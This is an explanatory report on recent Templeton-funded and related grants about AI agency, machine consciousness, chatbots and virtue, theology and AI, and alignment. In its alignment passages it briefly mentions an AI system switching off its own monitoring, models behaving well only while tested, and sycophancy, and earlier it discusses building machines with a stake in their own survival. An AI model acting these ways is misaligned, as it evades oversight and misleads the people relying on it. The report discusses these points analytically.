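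A robot vacuum cleaner that finds its own charger is a harder case. If its information about the charger's location is scrambled, its battery goes flat. The robot therefore has some semantic information if survival means staying charged, but almost none if survival means keeping its body intact, because a robot with a flat battery can sit in a cupboard for years and then start again. This choice of definition doesn't arise for most organisms, because a body that stops maintaining itself soon falls apart.

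Organisms and present machines do differ in this way, but the difference comes from how people build machines. An engineer could make a robot that had to find materials and repair its own parts, or a program that had to earn the money for its own computing and disappeared if it failed. Both would have semantic information by the 2018 definition. The argument is therefore a reason to doubt that current AI systems have goals of their own, and it also suggests roughly how to build one that does.

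The measure also leaves out information that serves goals other than survival. A hunger striker acts deliberately on a goal, but the information that guides the strike does nothing to keep the striker alive. Some human goals may have grown out of the need to survive, but they no longer depend on it. If people can have goals unrelated to staying alive, a machine may not need a stake in its own survival to have goals.

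Some of the language around the grant assumes more than the researchers have shown. The University of Rochester says machines do whatever people have programmed them to do. This does not describe modern AI well, because engineers train these systems and often cannot predict their behaviour in detail. Frank says only living things show "real intelligence", which, if meant as a definition, settles the question about machines before the research starts. The team's stated plan is more open, since it is to find out under what conditions an artificial system might show features of agency and to compare those features with those of living things.

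### Opposed views on foundation-funded platforms

The foundation also funds public programmes in which scientists disagree about whether a machine could be conscious, which is a separate question from whether it could have goals. It lists a grant of $3,787,552 for Rethinking Reality, a series from the World Science Foundation. That is almost twice the total of the four grants to the producers of Closer to Truth.

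On 21 August 2026 the series featured a conversation between the physicists Brian Greene and Marcelo Gleiser, who teaches at Dartmouth and has won the Templeton Prize. World Science Festival's *Are There Limits To What Physics Can Explain?* (2026) says they discussed why Gleiser does not believe a machine could ever be conscious. Gleiser had set out related ideas in *The Blind Spot*, a 2024 book written with Frank and the philosopher Evan Thompson. The three argue that scientists often mistake their abstract models for the reality they describe, and that a computer model of thinking is one such abstraction. In their view, a mind belongs to a living body, for which things matter because it has to keep itself alive. A program can process words about hunger without having a body that needs food.

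Agüera y Arcas, the Google researcher who spoke at the launch, takes nearly the opposite position. According to an announcement for an earlier talk in San Francisco (SF Station, 2025), he argues that AI is a natural consequence of evolution and that some current systems have a claim to intelligence, consciousness and free will.

Part of the case comes from experiments in artificial life. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues filled a simulation with short strings of random computer code, joined them in random pairs, ran each pair as a program and separated them again. After many rounds, programs that copied themselves often appeared and took over, although nobody had written them. Agüera y Arcas concludes that life is a kind of computation, so there is no sharp line between a living thing and a machine. He also argues that animals do better if they can predict what others will do, and that an animal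 that applies this ability to itself has a model of its own thoughts and choices. In his view, being conscious is mostly a matter of having such a model.

The soup experiment is good evidence that copying, and something like purpose, can arise in a computer without a designer, but it does not show that any of the programs feel anything. Inferring experience from a self-model requires accepting that consciousness consists in what a system does, which Gleiser rejects. AI systems' statements about themselves are weak evidence either way, because these systems have learned from so much human writing about inner life that they could make such statements whether or not they had an inner life themselves.

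Gleiser's claim that no machine could ever be conscious is also hard to defend. He and Greene discussed what it would mean for scientists to create life from scratch in a laboratory. If scientists succeeded, they would have manufactured a living body, and Gleiser would have to explain why it could not be conscious or why it was not a machine. The argument that consciousness requires a living body is much stronger against chatbots than against every machine anyone might build.

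The neuroscientist Christof Koch, a guest on the foundation's podcast in June 2026, disagrees with both of them. He favours integrated information theory, one of the two theories in TWCF's 256-person test. It implies that an ordinary digital computer has almost no consciousness, whatever program it runs, because of how its circuits are connected, while hardware wired more like a brain might have a good deal.

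The John Templeton Foundation says that appearing on Templeton Ideas, its online magazine and podcast, doesn't affect who receives grants. These speakers disagree with one another, which suggests that the foundation isn't choosing them for their views. By contrast, Longview Philanthropy directly supports work on AI consciousness and welfare through the University of Toronto's *Artificial Consciousness Initiative*. The initiative is a three-year pilot, starting in autumn 2026, on how to tell whether an AI system is conscious and what would be good or bad for it.

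## Grants on AI, human values and religion, 2025 and 2026

Most of the foundation's recent AI grants fund work on how AI affects people's character, education and faith. This section lists the grants with a confirmed amount.

| Project | Leader | Institution | Amount | Start or announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing Character Virtues with AI Conversational Agents | Louis Tay | Purdue University | $3,591,675 | 2025 |
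| Virtue and flourishing in the age of AI | Anna Leshinskaya | UC Irvine (University of California) | $257,797 | 2025 |
| From Despair to Hope (AI is one of five themes) | Tom Greggs, Jonathan Lewis-Jong | Center of Theological Inquiry | $4,492,891 | 2025 |
| Virtual Institute for the Physics of Agentic Intelligence | Gourab Ghoshal | University of Rochester | $4.2 million | June 2026 |
| University courses on human flourishing in the age of AI | Meghan Sullivan (institute director) | University of Notre Dame | $2.04 million | November 2026 |
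| God and the Machine | Lyndon Drake | University of Oxford | £1.6 million | December 2026 |

The 2025 entries come from the John Templeton Foundation's list of grants that became active in the first half of that year, and the 2026 entries come from the universities' announcements. Life Sciences grants, grants from the second half of 2025 and unpublicised awards may be missing. Grants on wider subjects that involve AI may also be missing, including some of the nine in the foundation's *Announcing $8M in New Projects to Cultivate Character in the Digital Age*. Several other AI projects have no confirmed amount and appear only in the text below.

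AI was a minor subject for the foundation in the first half of 2025. Its list for that period has 74 grants outside Life Sciences, worth about $117 million in total. Of these, only the Purdue and Irvine grants have AI in their titles, and together they make up about 3 per cent of the money.

### Can a chatbot build character?

Tay, a psychologist at Purdue, studies conversational agents, the chatbots that people increasingly use for counselling, coaching and companionship. According to the university, there is some evidence that these agents can temporarily relieve negative emotions, but there are also many stories of people, especially teenagers, forming unhealthy attachments to them.

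In the John Templeton Foundation's description of the grant, the researchers conjecture that nearly all current agents are designed for the wrong goal. Companies train them to keep people engaged or amused, which may not improve people's character. The researchers think an agent would do more good if it prompted pride in an achievement or gratitude towards someone else, and if its designers considered the user's long-term good and other people's interests. They also think the architecture of present systems is too short-term to support the slow growth of a virtue. Their greater worry is "moral atrophy", as when someone who always confides in a chatbot that takes their side gets little practice in apologising.

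The three-year project starts with focus groups of experts from several disciplines. The team will use their advice to propose technical approaches to building agents that promote virtue. It will then test the agents in experiments and in longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time. The team plans to measure behaviour using data such as phone records and videos, and to release datasets and the agents as open-source software.

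Measuring behaviour is a good choice, because people who have spent weeks talking to a chatbot about generosity may well describe themselves as generous on a questionnaire. But the team has to design and build the agents before it can test them, so its "long-term" results will probably cover months rather than years. Two comparison groups would also help, one with an ordinary chatbot and one with no chatbot. If the people without a chatbot did best, the right advice would be to use these agents less.

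Tay and two collaborators at the University of Toronto, Vold and Anderson, argue in the commentary *Psychological Sciences researcher* that generative AI offers new opportunities if people design it thoughtfully.

Leshinskaya's grant at Irvine is much smaller, just under the $260,000 that the foundation often treats as the limit for a small project. Leshinskaya, a cognitive scientist, has studied how language models represent human moral values, which is closer to alignment research than anything in the Purdue plan. The grant's title could refer to people's virtues, the machine's or both.

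Another project will test whether AI can make people more open-minded. The researchers plan a series of randomised controlled trials in which AI agents join online discussions, according to the John Templeton Foundation. An agent might help someone notice a blind spot or phrase a point so that opponents will listen, but it might also reinforce the person's biases. The trials will run on a research platform the team built with an earlier grant from the foundation, and Duke University and the US government will also contribute. Random assignment gives this project an advantage over most work on AI and society because it lets the researchers separate the agent's effect from differences between people who choose to talk to one and people who don't.

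The foundation's interest in AI and virtue goes back a few years. The John Templeton Foundation's *Virtuous AI* describes a project at the Graduate Theological Union in Berkeley, which planned three online conferences for 2023, with hosts in Berkeley, Seoul and Rome, and three edited volumes to follow. The organisers asked how AI would affect the evolution of culture and virtue, whether it could help people acquire virtues, and whether an AI system could have virtues of its own. Tay's project takes up the second question. None of the larger grants since then is plainly about the third, which is the hardest because, on Aristotle's account, a generous person gives for the right reasons and from a settled disposition. A record of generous acts would therefore not be enough to show that a machine was generous.

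### Fifty new courses

Heinzekehr reports that the Notre Dame grant will help more than 50 academics, at the university and elsewhere, each develop a course on questions raised by AI. They can come from any discipline, but every course must draw on virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that starts from good character instead of rules or consequences. Each academic will spend three weeks at Notre Dame in the summer, work on the course for a year and present it in public. The university will name the first group in early 2027.

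The foundation funded an earlier version of this programme, on human flourishing in general. Olsen, in *Notre Dame Institute for Advanced Study receives $2.97 million grant*, describes a plan for 15 academics over three years, or about $198,000 each. The new grant provides at most about $41,000 each. Other funders are presumably paying part of the cost this time, as the foundation's rules on renewing large grants would normally require.

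One likely source is the Lilly Endowment, an Indianapolis foundation that supports religious causes. It gave the same Notre Dame institute $50.8 million for a faith-based approach to AI ethics, according to In Trust's *Reflecting in an AI World*. The institute built that work around five principles (dignity, embodiment, love, transcendence and agency), which the new courses will also emphasise. Lilly's award is about 25 times the size of the John Templeton Foundation's, so Templeton is not the main funder of religious thinking about AI even at an institute it has supported for years.

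### Theology and machines that interpret

Drake, who works in both theology and AI, leads God and the Machine at Oxford's Ian Ramsey Centre for Science and Religion. The team regards AI systems as powerful tools that come between people and the world, affecting how people think and act. According to the University of Oxford, the team hopes to move past a choice between technological utopia and dystopian fear.

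In the experimental part of the project, researchers will study how large language models, the systems behind chatbots, deal with theological texts. They might, for example, ask a model to explain a parable, tell it that the reader is Catholic or Baptist, and see whether the explanation changes. They could also look for readings that no religious tradition has held. The team is hiring a full-time researcher in language models for this work, an unusual hire for a theology faculty.

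In the other part, theologians will examine how AI systems are already changing what people want, what they think they know and how they form political loyalties. A believer who asks a chatbot what a passage of scripture means, instead of a priest or study group, may get the same interpretation but miss the relationships. Chatbot companies measure how satisfied that person is with the answer, but they have little reason to measure the effect on the study group.

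The Oxford team has already decided that language models are "different in kind from human interpreters", because models do not take part in life as people do. Its experiments can't test this claim, because even if experts could not tell a model's commentary from a scholar's, the team could still say that the model had not interpreted anything. The experiments can show whether not taking part in life affects the text a model produces, and if so where. For instance, a model might do well on grammar and sources but badly on grief, or it might do equally well on all three. Doing equally well would be awkward for the team, but it would not refute the team's view.

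A scholar of religion is studying people who turn to AI for spiritual guidance. The John Templeton Foundation lists the project's main products as a space where local people can share stories about religion and AI, a public lecture series, a short podcast series and a book, *The Religion of AI Observed*. The project's leader is probably John Modern of Franklin & Marshall College in Pennsylvania. The researcher will work with members of the Institute of the Mechanical Surround, which Modern co-directs, according to Franklin & Marshall College's *John L Modern*.

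The project's main question is how people's ways of interpreting, remembering and mourning change when they turn to a machine for help. Stories are a reasonable way to find out what that is like, but they will not show how common it is or whether it does people any good. The researcher also assumes that generative AI works without any concept of meaning. That is true of the training objective, which is to predict text, but may not be true of what a model learns. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello and found that it had developed an internal record of the board. Whether such a record amounts to meaning is disputed, so the researcher's assumption needs an argument to support it.

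The largest grant in the table, $4.5 million to the Center of Theological Inquiry (CTI), is only partly for AI. CTI, an independent institute in Princeton, will use the money for a three-year theological project on how people can move from despair to hope. CTI's *Fresh Thinking Issue #15* (2025) lists AI as one of the project's five areas, alongside civic society, health, education and entrepreneurship. An even split would give AI about $900,000.

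Some of the foundation's other projects in this area start from outside Christianity. Granted AI's *Jewish Thought and Jewish Education for the Digital Future* describes support for meetings of Jewish professionals, technologists and academics on technology and AI. The foundation is also funding Staying Human, a 15-episode podcast for young adults with Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT. Its guests will discuss AI as one of several upheavals.

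### Donald MacKay and the charge of behaviourism

One project plans a research network inspired by Donald MacKay, a British physicist and Christian who turned to the study of the brain. According to the John Templeton Foundation, MacKay declined an invitation to the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College where AI research began as a field. The organisers say AI research still lacks what he would have brought to it, above all the view that intelligence is more than computation and must include meaning, will and moral awareness. They trace many of today's ethical problems with AI to a limited understanding of the human person. They plan to survey existing scholarship and hold two meetings, one small and one large, to bring computer scientists together with philosophers, social scientists and theologians.

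MacKay's views fit the organisers' position less neatly than this suggests. In a 1951 paper, "Mindlike Behaviour in Artefacts", MacKay took seriously the idea that a machine could behave much as a mind does. MacKay later argued that even a complete mechanical explanation of someone's brain would not make it false that the person had made a choice, because the two accounts describe the same events from different standpoints. The organisers ask, "What if the human mind is more than a mere computer?" MacKay could have accepted that the brain is a mechanism and still insisted that a person is more than a mechanism.

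The organisers complain that AI developers treat values in "a minimal, behaviorist way". Behaviourist psychologists studied what people do and left out what they think or feel. The complaint fits a common method of training chatbots quite well. People pick the better of two answers to the same question, and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like those they picked. If one person picks a blunt answer because it is honest and another picks it because it is short, the developer records the same choice for both but not the difference in their values.

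Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, can fairly reply that many of them noticed this problem too and have been working on it. In 2024 Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman had a language model interview 500 Americans about how a chatbot should respond to three divisive requests, including one for advice about abortion. The model asked people what they thought was worth paying attention to in such a situation, and why. Participants then judged which of the resulting values were wiser in which circumstances. About 89 per cent felt that the process had represented them well, and a similar share thought the outcome fair even if it did not favour their own value. In January 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a long constitution for them that mostly explains the reasons behind the values the company wants them to have.

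Alignment researchers can also defend paying close attention to behaviour. An AI system that switches off its own monitoring is dangerous whether or not it has a will. Defining intelligence to require moral awareness would exclude this system without making it any safer. Researchers who think behaviour is not enough usually worry that a model might behave well only while someone is testing it, a concern that requires no theory of the human person. Some of them therefore examine the internal workings of models.

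This answers most of the complaint about methods, but it doesn't fully answer the network's concern about whose values developers use and how much of a person's moral life is lost when a company turns it into training data. Three requests and 500 Americans are a small start on that. Religion scholars writing for The Immanent Frame, including Modern, similarly argue that people who talk about aligning AI with "human values" tend to forget how varied and contested those values are. They also suspect that talk of a coming robot god distracts from the growing power of a few companies. The network would contribute most by finding values that current training methods miss and a way to test for them.

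The organisers also need to say whether their view of intelligence is a definition or a discovery. The John Templeton Foundation has since asked for this kind of clarity in its 2026 call for theological and philosophical work, where it told applicants to specify and question the conception of intelligence they were using, whether human, divine or of some other kind.

### Safety, alignment and AI welfare

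None of the titles of the 74 grants from early 2025 refers to AI safety, alignment or the welfare of AI systems. Neither do the titles of 18 grants on the John Templeton Foundation's website in August 2026, although one is "New technologies and enduring values: designing a human future in the age of AI". These titles are a small sample from more than 5,000 grants, and a grant for safety research might not mention it in its title. But the foundation did not ask for technical safety research in its 2026 guidance, so it seems unlikely to have a large programme of it.

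Some of the foundation's projects are close to AI safety research. The MacKay network's organisers want to develop new methods and tools for bringing human values into AI development, and many alignment researchers would describe their own work the same way. Tay's criticism of chatbots that please people in the short term overlaps with safety researchers' concern about sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell people what they want to hear. But Tay is asking what developers should intend their systems to do, while technical safety researchers mostly try to make a system do what its developers already intend.

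The foundation has done less on AI welfare. It has invited proposals for measuring consciousness in artificial systems, and good measurements would matter to anyone deciding whether such systems can suffer. But none of its known grants is for finding out what would be good or bad for an AI system.

The foundation's sister charity, Templeton World Charity Foundation, has gone further towards alignment. It awarded $999,986 to Seth Lazar of the Australian National University for *Language Model Agents and Society*, a three-year study of what AI agents built on language models could do to society. Another team funded by the charity wants to extract the range of human values from language models, fill the gaps with data from representative groups of people, and compute compromises on moral questions. Human raters will judge whether these compromises are better than those from rival methods. The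 team also predicts that seeing the compromises will make people less hostile to political opponents, which seems optimistic.

Excluding the CTI grant, the awards in the table total about $12 million, at $1.30 to the pound. Excluding the Rochester work on the physics of agency as well leaves about $8 million. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety since renamed Coefficient Giving, announced in early 2025 that it planned to spend roughly $40 million on technical safety research in five months. Most of Templeton's $12 million will be spread over three years, at about $4 million a year.
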